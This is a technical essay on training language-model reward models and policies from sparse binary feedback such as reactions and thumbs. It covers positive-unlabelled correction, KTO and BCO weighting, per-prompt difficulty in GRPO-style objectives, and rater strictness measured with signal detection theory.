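A developer might try to avoid selective clicking by using every message and counting those without a reaction as bad. Han and colleagues labelled their data this way. It's a reasonable choice for predicting hearts, which was their stated aim, but the result is not an estimate of how many users were satisfied. If only satisfied users react, and they do so with probability c(x), then

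P(reaction) = P(good) · c(x)

Suppose a coding answer satisfies 90% of users and 0.1% of those satisfied users react, while a reply about a user's weekend satisfies 45% and 1% of those satisfied users react. The weekend reply gets five times as many reactions per message, although it satisfies half as many users.

Counting silence as bad also shrinks the gaps between responses to the same prompt. Responses that satisfy 50% and 90% of users are 2.2 apart in log-odds. If only 1% of satisfied users react, the reaction rates are 0.5% and 0.9%, which are 0.59 apart. At such low rates, the log-odds of a reaction are almost equal to log P(good) + log c(x), where c(x) is the share of satisfied users who react. A reward intended to be the log-odds of approval is therefore approximately the log of the probability of approval, plus an offset for each prompt.

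Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study this problem with passive signals such as copying an answer. Users often copy a satisfactory answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy part of an open-ended chat, even one they enjoy. When nobody copies an answer, the log looks the same whether the answer disappointed a user who would have copied a better one, pleased a user who had no reason to copy it, or disappointed a user who never copies anything.

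Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as an example. A diagnosis usually means that the patient has the disease, but a missing diagnosis may only mean that the patient never saw a doctor. The simplest assumption is that every positive case has the same chance c of getting a label. Then

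P(labelled) = c · P(positive)

A model that treats the unlabelled cases as negative will rank all cases correctly, and dividing its output by c, the share of positive cases that are labelled, gives the true probability. For example, if 2% of satisfied users react to any given message, a reaction rate of 1.2% means that 60% of users were satisfied.

Finding c is difficult. A reaction rate of 1.2% could equally mean that 30% were satisfied and 4% of them reacted. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, explain that one can't determine c from the data without a further assumption. A common one is that some recognisable group of cases is certain to be positive. If the highest reaction rate for any kind of response is 2%, and every user is satisfied with that kind, then c must be 2%. But if the best responses satisfy only 80% of users, c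 is 2.5%, and every estimate of satisfaction that uses 2% is a quarter too high.

Bekker and colleagues then allow the chance that a good case gets a label to vary from case to case. If it can vary without restriction, the developer can't correct for it, because a low rate of labels could always come from either a low chance of labeling or low quality. They therefore assume that the chance depends on fewer features than quality does. For a chatbot, it might depend only on the subject of the conversation, and the developer could then estimate a separate c for each subject.

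That would correct for users who rarely react to coding answers, but only if the extra assumption holds within every subject. Suppose the chatbot is bad at law, and its best legal answers satisfy only 40% of users, of whom 1% react. The highest reaction rate is then 0.4%. A developer who assumes that these answers satisfy everyone will set c to 0.4% and conclude that they are perfect. The zero for law would then depend on how well this chatbot answers legal questions, which an absolute reward was supposed to avoid.

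The correction is simple when the chance of a label is known. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 2% of those react, giving 12 reactions and 988 silent users. Each reaction represents 50 satisfied users, 49 of them silent. The developer therefore counts 12 × 50 = 600 good labels and 988 − 12 × 49 = 400 bad ones, which are the correct totals. Bekker and colleagues prove that this weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the training loss. But the weighting is sensitive to errors in the estimated chance. A developer who thinks that only 1% react will count 1,200 good labels and −200 bad ones. Estimates that are too low are especially harmful because they make good responses look more common than they are.

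### How well the corrections work

ImplicitRM, a method proposed by Wang, Yang and colleagues, trains one network to estimate the chance that a user is satisfied and another to estimate the chance that the user reacts. It uses both estimates to count each silent example as partly good and partly bad. For instance, if the networks estimate a 60% chance that a user is satisfied and a 50% chance that the user reacts, a silent user has a 43% chance of being satisfied, so the example counts as 0.43 of a good label and 0.57 of a bad one.

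They tested the method on three datasets with known true labels, after hiding some of the good labels to imitate missing reactions. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each model's predictions explain. Unlike AUROC, which depends only on the order of the predictions, R² also falls when they are too high or too low overall.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
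|---|---|---|---|
| Count silence as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| ImplicitRM without a learned chance of reacting | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Counting a missing reaction as a bad label is the worst choice here, and even a rough correction helps a lot. Correction helps less as reactions become more common. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than the uncorrected model's when 10% of the good examples had a visible reaction, and about 0.10 higher when 90% did.

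It is less clear whether ImplicitRM would find the right zero on real data. Wang and colleagues prove that its loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities behind the division are correct, but those estimates come from the two networks that the method is still training. The likelihood of the observed reactions depends only on the product of the two networks' outputs. An estimate that a response satisfies 60% of users, 2% of whom react, therefore fits the data as well as an estimate that it satisfies 2%, 60% of whom react. Both networks take the same representation of the prompt and response as input, so the method doesn't impose the restriction that Bekker and colleagues consider necessary.

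The simulation was also easier than a real log. It made the chance of a reaction depend on an example's true label, so it didn't reproduce the difference between factual questions and open-ended chat that motivated the method. Its sparsest test left 10% of good examples visible. With hearts on 0.1% of messages, only 1% of good messages would be visible, even if just one message in ten pleased its reader.

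Developers can also apply this kind of correction when training a policy directly. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* presents C-BPO, which adapts a model to one user's writing style. It treats that user's past writing as good and other people's as unlabelled, because much of what others write would suit the user too. The loss for treating other people's writing as bad therefore includes a contribution from writing that should have counted as good. C-BPO subtracts an estimate of that contribution and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

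In the main test, KTO and BCO treated other people's writing as simply bad. On all five writing tasks, their output overlapped less in individual words with the user's real texts than the output of supervised fine-tuning on the user's own writing. On a second measure that also accounts for word order, both beat fine-tuning at writing abstracts but not on the other four tasks. C-BPO beat fine-tuning on all five tasks by both measures. For headlines, the overlap in individual words was 0.191 for KTO, 0.197 for BCO, 0.203 for fine-tuning and 0.215 for C-BPO. The size of C-BPO's subtraction can't be calculated from the labels alone, because it depends on how much the users have in common. The researchers estimated this by comparing numerical representations of the users' past writing.

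### What class weights repair

A simpler response to a skewed base rate is to give the rarer label more weight. KTO has a weight λ_D for good examples and λ_U for bad ones. If the dataset contains n_D good and n_U bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 3/2

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, the weight on each bad example (λ_U) could be 1 and the weight on each good example (λ_D) between 10 and 15. The range comes from experiments, not theory, and they suggest giving bad examples the greater total weight in tasks such as preventing toxic output.

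"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tests how much imbalance KTO can tolerate by randomly discarding good examples before training Llama-7B. Even with 90% of them discarded, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs. λ_D was set to 13.33 and λ_U to 1, so the good examples together had 1.33 times the weight of the bad ones. This is good evidence that KTO doesn't need balanced data.

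The choice of weights can matter a lot even when the data are balanced. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, with equal numbers of good and bad examples and λ_U fixed at 1, the percentages of correct answers on the reasoning and maths tests described earlier were:

| λ_D | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| 0.75 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| 1.33 | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 43.0 |

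A weight of 1.33 is within the recommended range but lowered the BBH score by 7 points, so the rule is only a starting point.

The weights also move the line between good and bad. With equal weights, KTO pushes a response up if more than half of its labels are good. With unequal weights, it pushes the response up if the share of good labels exceeds

λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

In the experiment with 90% of the good examples missing, this cut-off is 7%. It is less lenient than it looks, because discarding the examples divided the odds of a good label by ten. A response with 7% good labels in the reduced data would have had about 43% in the full data. The weights therefore put the cut-off close to its original 50%, and a λ_D of exactly 10 would have restored it.

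The calculation works because Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded good examples at random. If one label in eleven is good because the chatbot really is bad, the rule still gives a λ_D between 10 and 15. The cut-off is then approval by between 6% and 9% of real users, so KTO will push up a response that 85% of them dislike. For a chatbot with ten good labels for every bad one, balancing the total weights raises the cut-off to 91%, and KTO will push down a response that 85% of users like. This may be what a developer wants, since a model has to learn from the best answers it gives, even if a weak model's best are still bad. But the cut-off then depends on the model's average performance, so it is no longer an absolute standard.

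In BCO, weights add log(λ_D/λ_U) to the implicit reward that minimises the loss for each response, the same constant that resampling would add. They don't add any information about the rarer label. A hundred good examples with a weight of 10 have the same total influence as a thousand with a weight of 1, but they cover no more prompts.

Balancing the weights doesn't necessarily balance the reference point, because training methods often estimate it from whatever examples are in the batch. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* warns that BCO's reference point drifts toward the more common label if the developer averages the implicit rewards of all examples. Suppose good examples average 1 and bad ones average −1. The midpoint is 0, but with nine bad examples for every good one, the joint average is −0.8. C-BPO keeps a separate running average for each label and uses the midpoint of the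 two. In its tests, the separate averages mattered most when the target user had written little and other users' texts outnumbered the user's own by 1.5 to 1. In that case, C-BPO without them did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The difference faded with more of the user's own writing.

KTO's z0 has a related weakness because KTO estimates it from mismatched responses in the batch. If most of those responses are bad, the model may have learned to make them less likely after any prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this can make the estimate too low. Changing the weights λ_D and λ_U doesn't correct it, because they aren't used to calculate z0.

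Weights therefore control the total influence of each label, and can undo a shift that is the same for every prompt but not one that varies between prompts. In the example of selective clicking, suppose relationship advice and coding each supply half of the clicks. The dataset as a whole has a base rate of 50%, so the default weights satisfy the rule. KTO will then make relationship advice more likely if it satisfies more than 25% of users, but a coding answer only if it satisfies more than 75%. Raising λ_D to 3 lowers the coding cut-off to 50% and the relationship cut-off to 10%. Any other choice of weights also moves both cut-offs in the same direction, and the odds at the coding cut-off remain nine times those at the relationship cut-off.

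## How prompt difficulty enters the reward

Even if every user rated every response, a chatbot would get more good labels on some prompts than on others, because some prompts are easier for it. A reward model trained on those labels learns which prompts are easy as well as which responses are good. We can write its output as a sum:

r(x,y) = a(x) + b(x,y)

Here a(x) is the average reward of the reference policy's responses to prompt x, and b(x,y) is how far response y lies above or below that average. If a coding question has two equally likely answers with rewards of −2 and 0, then a is −1, and b is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. Since a(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, only b(x,y) can distinguish better responses from worse ones.

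Knowing a(x) is still useful. A product could send a question to a stronger model when a(x) is low, and information about prompts helped to pick training data in the HelpSteer selection test described earlier. But a reward model can look accurate because of a(x) even when its b(x,y) is useless.

### A classifier that never reads the response

Suppose half of a chatbot's traffic is writing and half is coding. Users approve of 90% of its writing responses and 30% of its coding responses. A classifier whose only input is the domain scores every writing response 0.9 and every coding response 0.3.

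If scores above 0.5 count as good, this classifier is right about 90% of the writing responses and 70% of the coding ones, so its accuracy is 80%. Calling every response good would be right only 60% of the time. The classifier's AUROC is also high, at 0.81. Writing supplies 75% of the good responses and coding supplies 87.5% of the bad ones, so if we pair a random good response with a random bad one, the good one comes from writing and the bad one from coding 66% of the time. The classifier ranks all of those pairs correctly. Another 31% of pairs come from the same domain and tie, which counts as half correct.

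Yet the classifier gives all responses to a given prompt the same score, so a developer who sampled four answers and kept the highest-scoring one would be choosing at random.

A second classifier's scores don't reflect which domain is easier, but they rank a good response above a bad one 70% of the time, whichever prompts the responses answer. Its AUROC is 0.70, which is lower than the first classifier's on pooled data, so a developer who compared the two that way would keep the first, even though it can't improve anything.

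Computing AUROC separately for each prompt and then averaging exposes the problem. The domain-only classifier then gets 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and the other classifier gets 0.70. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a per-question score of this kind for maths problems and builds a training objective from it. The test needs at least one good and one bad response to the same prompt, which an ordinary log of thumbs rarely contains, so a developer would have to sample extra responses to a few hundred prompts and have people label them. The AUROC for the hearts reward model in the previous section was pooled across prompts, so part of it may reflect which conversations attract hearts.

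The prompt can also affect labels that a model produces. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) train a model on a small set of comparisons and use it to label thousands of unpaired responses. They pool the scores of all the winners and losers, find the threshold that misclassifies the fewest of them, and mark every unpaired response above it as good. The score is based on the average log-probability of the response's tokens, which tends to be higher for prompts with predictable answers. A poor response to such a prompt could therefore be marked as good.

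With 611 comparisons, the method brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval, against 18.2% for the best alternative. But the unpaired responses came from a dataset meant for supervised fine-tuning, so most were probably decent. The win rate also doesn't show how many of the labels were right.

### How BCO balances good and bad within each kind of prompt

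Jung and colleagues noticed the domain mismatch between good and bad responses while proving that BCO's cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. The proof adds the loss on a good response to the loss on a bad response to the same prompt. In real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the good and bad losses are averaged over different prompts. For example, if a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its good responses will be to writing prompts and most of its bad ones to coding prompts.

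Their remedy is to multiply the loss on each bad example by the odds that its prompt came from the good set:

w(x) = P(good set | x) / P(bad set | x)

For 2,000 labels from the example, the weights are:

| Domain | Good labels | Bad labels | Weight on each bad label | Total weight of bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 900 | 100 | 9 | 900 |
| Coding | 300 | 700 | 0.43 | 300 |

Good and bad labels now have equal weight within each domain, so the domain no longer helps to predict the label. The loss can fall further only if the model learns to tell responses apart.

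The weights also remove any shared standard across different kinds of prompts. They lower the log-odds of a good label by 2.20 in writing and raise them by 0.85 in coding, so a writing response that 90% of users approve of and a coding response that 30% approve of both score zero. A positive score means a response is better than usual for its kind of prompt, which is what training needs but isn't an absolute judgment.

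Strictly, the proof requires the ratio of a prompt's frequency in the good set to its frequency in the bad set, which equals the odds only if the two sets are the same size. In the example, writing makes up 75% of the good set and 12.5% of the bad set, so its ratio is 6. For coding, the ratio is 0.29. The odds are 1.5 times this ratio in both domains because there are 1.5 times as many good labels as bad ones. This does little harm, since a factor that is the same for every prompt can't reintroduce the difference between domains.

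Jung and colleagues estimate the odds by converting each prompt into a list of numbers with a small text-embedding model and fitting a logistic regression to those numbers. A more powerful classifier might do worse because, if each prompt has only one response, it could memorise which prompts got a thumbs-down and assign them odds near zero, which would effectively remove the bad examples from training. Averaging eight regressions fitted to different parts of the data raised StableLM-2's win rate from 14.60% to 16.16%. In the same test, reweighting without BCO's reference point δ gave 14.84%, about one percentage point more than using the reference point alone.

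In a separate experiment, Jung and colleagues varied how much the good and bad prompts overlapped. They took good examples from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and bad examples from FLAN, a collection of language-processing tasks. They then replaced a share b of the data with prompts from both sources that each had a good and a bad response. At b = 0.25, 87.5% of the ShareGPT labels and 12.5% of the FLAN labels are good, so exact odds would give weights of 7 and 1/7.

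At that level of overlap, KTO and unweighted BCO both made StableLM-2 worse on FLAN prompts than it was before this training, while weighted BCO still improved it. The decline probably happened because training lowered the probability of nearly every FLAN response in the data, and the lost probability went to unlabelled responses, which were not necessarily better.

This is the most direct evidence in the literature on unpaired training that differences between prompts can harm a policy. But the separation was artificial and quite extreme, and the test covered one small model and 300 prompts from each source.

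Reweighting by prompt assumes that the good and bad sets differ only in their prompts. For any given prompt, the good and bad responses that could have occurred must have the same distribution in both sets. Suppose most of the bad labels come from an older version of the chatbot that wrote in long paragraphs, and most of the good ones from a newer version that uses lists. Reweighting doesn't remove this difference, so the model can still learn to prefer lists.

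Balancing good and bad labels within each domain may not fully explain the gains. Jung and colleagues also tried a weight based on how uncertain the classifier was about a prompt. This weight doesn't balance the labels within a domain, but it also beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. Another variant left the bad examples unweighted and weighted the good ones by the inverse odds, which balances each domain just as well but puts more emphasis on coding. It gave the best results on one simulated dataset and did worse than no reweighting on another.

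### Online training measures each prompt against itself

In online reinforcement learning, the model answers each training prompt several times and a checker marks the answers, so the good rate of a prompt is available directly. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the group. If k of G answers are good, the difference is

- 1 − k/G for a good answer
- −k/G for a bad answer

In a typical group of ten from the example, a good writing answer gets +0.1 and a bad one −0.9, while a good coding answer gets +0.7 and a bad one −0.3. These values would be the same if the checker awarded 5 and 4 instead of 1 and 0, because adding 4 to every score also adds 4 to the mean. Subtracting the mean removes a(x) completely, but it also removes the label's absolute zero. Answers are then scored relative to the model's current good rate on that prompt, which rises as the model improves.

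If all the answers in a group are good, or all are bad, every difference is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. With a good rate of p, the probability of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight responses, the chance that all eight get the same label is 43% on a prompt where 90% of responses are good, 6% where 30% are good and 92% where 1% are good. Bay and Yearick applied the formula for this chance to Big-Math, a collection of maths problems with measured solve rates. Across 215,608 problems, 44% of groups of eight would have identical labels. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

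Discarding the absolute zero does less harm here than with a log of old clicks, because a misplaced zero adds only noise when the samples are fresh. But eight failures have the same effect on the model as eight successes, even though a developer would want to address the failures. Davis and Recht (2025) stress in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no algorithm can learn from a prompt if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer.

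With small groups, correct answers to hard prompts also get too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows this for groups that contain both good and bad answers. Suppose 1% of the model's answers to a prompt are good. Subtracting that rate from a reward of 1 would give a good answer 0.99. But a mixed group of eight has at least one good answer, so its mean is at least 1/8, and subtracting the mean leaves at most 0.875.

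GRPO then divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, but this doesn't fix the error. With exact rates, a correct answer to this prompt would get 9.95 after the division. If it is the only success in a group of eight, it gets 2.65, the maximum for a group of that size.

### The weight that each objective gives a prompt

That division brings the prompt's difficulty back as a multiplier. To see its effect, let R be the 0/1 label and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the change in the network's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. For large groups, three common training rules have these average updates on one prompt:

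Plain average: E[R · ∇log π] = ∇p

GRPO: E[(R − p) / √(p(1 − p)) · ∇log π] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

Log-likelihood: E[∇log π, over good answers only] = ∇p / p

The −p in the middle line drops out because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own answers. Each rule therefore raises the prompt's good rate, and they differ only in how much a given rise counts. Davis and Recht show that the rules maximise p, 2·arcsin√p and log p respectively. The last rule resembles the common practice of sampling several answers, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. The objectives p and log p are the probability and log-probability rewards from the second section, applied to a prompt's overall good rate.

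The large-group weights are very large on hard prompts, but real groups are small. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the log-likelihood weight for G samples as (1 − (1 − p)^G)/p. The table compares the large-group weights with those for groups of eight, using Bay and Yearick's exact formula for the GRPO values at that size.

| Good rate | Plain average | GRPO | Log-likelihood | GRPO, 8 samples | Log-likelihood, 8 samples |
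|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts equally, while log-likelihood gives it only to the hard ones. If 1% of the responses to a prompt are good, a small improvement on that prompt counts 100 times as much under log-likelihood as under the plain average, provided the developer can draw enough samples.

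With eight samples, that factor falls to 7.7, because the usual estimator averages over the successful answers and, as *RL2ML* (2026) states, returns zero if there are none. The weight can't exceed the number of samples, and a weight of 95 requires about 300 samples. GRPO has a milder version of the same problem. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of 11 achieves 95% of the large-group update on a prompt with a good rate of 50%, but a prompt with a good rate of 5% needs a group of 69.

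The value of a good label depends heavily on the prompt. With GRPO's large-group formula, a good answer gets 9.95 on a prompt where 1% of answers are good and 0.10 on one where 99% are good.

### Does GRPO favour hard prompts or neglect them?

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits GRPO's division on the grounds that it gives too much weight to prompts that are very hard or very easy. Li and colleagues objected in 2025 that GRPO gives those prompts too little weight. Both objections are correct because they use different measures of weight.

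Li and colleagues compare good and bad answers by subtracting the average ∇log π of the bad ones from that of the good ones. The gradient of the good rate p is p(1 − p) times this difference. On a prompt with a good rate of 1%, even a strong push toward the good answers changes the good rate slowly, because the model gives so few of them. Multiplying GRPO's weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) by p(1 − p) gives √(p(1 − p)), which is small for both hard and easy prompts.

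| Objective | Weight on a rise in the good rate | Weight on the contrast | Contrast weight at 1%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.04 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.20 |
| Log-likelihood | 1/p | 1 − p | 1.98 |
| Equal contrast (Li and colleagues) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 1 | 1 |

Dr. GRPO appears to increase the imbalance, as the last column shows, although Li and colleagues say that it reduces the imbalance without eliminating it. Compared with an evenly split prompt, a prompt with a good rate of 1% gets a fifth of the weight under GRPO and a twenty-fifth under Dr. GRPO. These relative weights matter more than the overall size of the updates, which a developer can offset by changing the learning rate.

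Li and colleagues give the contrast the same weight on every prompt. They say this eliminates the difficulty bias, but their rule still weights prompts by difficulty. Leaving aside clipping and adjustments for length, it maximises the log-odds of a good answer, so when the good rate is 1% or 99%, a rise in it counts 101 times as much as it does under the plain average. Davis and Recht reach nearly the same objective by replacing GRPO's standard deviation with the variance. Giving the good rate equal weight on every prompt means giving the contrast unequal weight, so no setting removes difficulty weighting from both.

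The experiments support giving very easy and very hard prompts more weight than GRPO does. When Li and colleagues removed the factor √(p(1 − p)) from GRPO while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, the share of questions the model always got right rose faster, and the share it always got wrong fell further. Their full method beat GRPO by an average of 7% across six maths benchmarks, but it also changes the clipping and the drift penalty.

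Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable probability of success. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, made progress on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, stalled on them. They also estimate that on Big-Math, prompts with extreme success rates supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

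Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of objective matters much. A flexible enough model, trained to completion, will answer every question correctly under any of these objectives. On a single question, they argue, all the objectives pose the same problem. They see no reason to prefer any of them to the plain average, although they allow that the choice may affect the course of training.

Their argument leaves out the drift penalty. With the penalty included, the objectives favor different policies even on a single prompt. Suppose the good rate starts at 10% and β = 1. The best policy has a good rate of 23% under the plain average, as in the closed form for 0/1 rewards, compared with 45% under 2·arcsin√p and 48% under log p. The extra weight on a hard prompt acts like a weaker drift penalty on that prompt.

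A model that almost never succeeds may also never start to improve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the log-likelihood objective for 0/1 rewards and mentions maths and coding as applications. In one test, which extended the method to graded rewards in a maze, it beat GRPO on both the average and the best of 32 attempts. GRPO's best-of-32 score had collapsed by the end of training.

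Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that their extension to graded rewards learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximise the average reward failed. Such results suggest that the weighting matters in practice, at least when success is very rare. They don't establish which weighting is right for a chatbot, where a developer may reasonably care more about common questions than about nearly impossible ones.

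### Raising the cut-off makes every prompt harder

A prompt's good rate depends on both the model's ability and where the labeller or developer sets the cut-off for "good". *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example. In one of its tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model has to work out a simulated user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user prefers. The model then states its estimate as a list of numbers, and a program measures how similar the list is to the user's true preferences. The reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise.

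Zou and colleagues trained the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at four cut-offs. They repeated the training with their own addition, which ends a conversation early when the model stops making progress.

| Similarity cut-off | PPO | PPO with early ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.33 | 63.00 |
| 0.88 | 42.00 | 49.00 |
| 0.90 | 33.67 | 37.67 |
| 0.95 | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.95 cut PPO's score from 55.33 to 4.33, although the task and the quality measure stayed the same. Zou and colleagues explain that a cut-off of 0.95 makes rewards too rare for PPO to learn effectively. Below about 0.80, nearly every attempt earns a reward, so the rewards barely distinguish good estimates from poor ones. GRPO has the same difficulty with groups whose attempts all earn the same reward. The early ending added 7 or 8 points at the two lower cut-offs and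 nothing at 0.95, which also suggests that PPO had little to learn from at 0.95.

The fall in the score probably overstates the loss of learning. The score is the percentage of estimates above a cut-off, and in the main experiments that cut-off is 0.88 for both the reward and the test. If the test's cut-off rose along with the reward's, even an unchanged model would have scored lower at 0.95. Scoring all four trained models by their average similarity, or against the same cut-off, would separate the effect of weaker learning from that of a stricter test.

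A single cut-off also discards information about how far above or below it a response falls. Ramasubramanian and colleagues write that a model may be unable to reach a high cut-off, but a low one provides no further reward for improvement once the model has passed it.

Their method, TailRL, uses every cut-off at once. For a reward between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the probability of exceeding a cut-off t, averaged over all values of t:

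E[r] = ∫ P(r > t) dt from 0 to 1

TailRL instead maximises the average of log P(r > t) over cut-offs t. This weights each cut-off by 1/P(r > t), so levels of quality that the model rarely reaches count for more.

In practice, TailRL divides the credit for each cut-off equally among the sampled responses that exceed it. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. All four exceed the cut-offs between 0 and 0.2, so each gets 0.05. Three exceed those between 0.2 and 0.5, and each gets another 0.10. Only the best response exceeds those between 0.5 and 0.9, so it gets the full 0.4. The totals are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55, so the best response gets 11 times the credit of the worst, although its reward is only 4.5 times as high. TailRL then subtracts the mean of these totals, so the point where credit changes from negative to positive also depends on the other responses to the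 same prompt.

This removes the need to pick a cut-off but requires a graded reward. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has already applied a cut-off, and the click doesn't show where that cut-off was.

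## Whether people draw the line in the same place

If two people label many of the same responses, comparing their labels can show whether their cut-offs differ. The argument for a shared zero holds only if cut-offs vary little between people and within one person over time. Psychologists have measured both kinds of variation, mostly with simpler material than chatbot answers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

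Two raters may label responses differently because they disagree about which are better, or because one of them is stricter. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these causes. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas. For thumbs, let H be the share of truly good responses that a rater approves, and F the share of truly bad ones. Then

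sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the rater tells good responses from bad ones, and is 0 for a rater who is guessing. The criterion measures strictness. It is positive for a rater who is too reluctant to approve and negative for one who is too willing.

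Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 responses, half of which are good.

| Rater | Good responses approved | Bad responses approved | All responses approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% | 61% | 80% | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| Strict | 72% | 8% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Both raters are equally good at telling responses apart, and each would pick a good response over a bad one about 92% of the time. But if the lenient rater labelled all of a product's poems and the strict one labelled all of its code, the poems would get twice as many thumbs-up even if they were no better than the code. The two raters' thresholds are 1.7 units of noise apart, and a reward model would learn that gap as a per-prompt offset.

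The calculation requires an independent verdict on which responses are good, which a log of thumbs doesn't contain.

### Agreement on ratings and on comparisons

A rater's strictness shouldn't affect which of two responses they prefer, so we might expect people to agree more when they compare responses than when they rate them singly. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this on 800 machine translations of TED talks from German into English. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time on a 5-point scale, and 14 compared them in 400 pairs. Some items appeared twice to measure each student's consistency.

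The table gives Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 5-point ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Agreement between raters was low, and about the same for both tasks. This is surprising because Kreutzer and colleagues chose pairs whose translations differed a lot according to an automatic metric, which should have made comparing easier. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters the difference could be due to chance.

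Standardising means subtracting a rater's average rating and dividing by the spread of that rater's ratings. It raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28, a statistically significant gain, so some students were stricter than others. But the gain was small, so strictness explains only a little of the disagreement. Dropping inconsistent raters raised agreement more. Among the eight most consistent students, agreement on standardised ratings was 0.51. Among the five most consistent students in the comparison task, agreement was 0.39.

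Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of data. The model trained on standardised ratings ranked translations more accurately than the Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons. Single judgements can therefore be at least as useful as comparisons when each rater judges many items and the developer corrects for strictness. Shoppers' ratings were much less useful in an earlier project. Training on 148,000 five-star ratings of translated product titles, about two per title, gave disappointing results, which the researchers blamed on unreliable ratings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers are more like the shoppers' ratings than the students'.

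### Correcting for each rater's threshold

Standardising works less well on binary labels than on finer grades. Suppose two raters form the same impression of every response, but one approves 80% of them and the other 40%. They give different labels to 40% of the responses, so α is only 0.17. Standardising raises α to 0.41, but α can't reach 1 because the raters still disagree about every response between their thresholds.

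Standardising also assumes that raters see similar material. The students did, but chatbot users choose their own questions. A user who approves 40% of answers may be strict or ask harder questions, and standardising treats both cases the same way.

A developer who has two annotators label the same responses can avoid this problem. In the threshold model with logistic errors and s = 1, the odds that annotator A approves a response are e^(u − τ_A), and similarly for annotator B. If their errors are independent, then for any response

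P(only A approves) / P(only B approves) = e^(τ_B − τ_A)

The quality u cancels, so the developer can combine easy and hard prompts. Suppose A approves 60 responses that B rejects, and B approves 20 that A rejects. The ratio is 3, so B's threshold is ln 3, or about 1.1 units, higher than A's. Subtracting this difference puts their labels on the same scale, although the scale's zero still depends on how strict the annotators are as a group. The formula assumes that B is stricter than A by the same amount on every prompt. If B is strict about code but not about poems, the developer needs a separate estimate for each.

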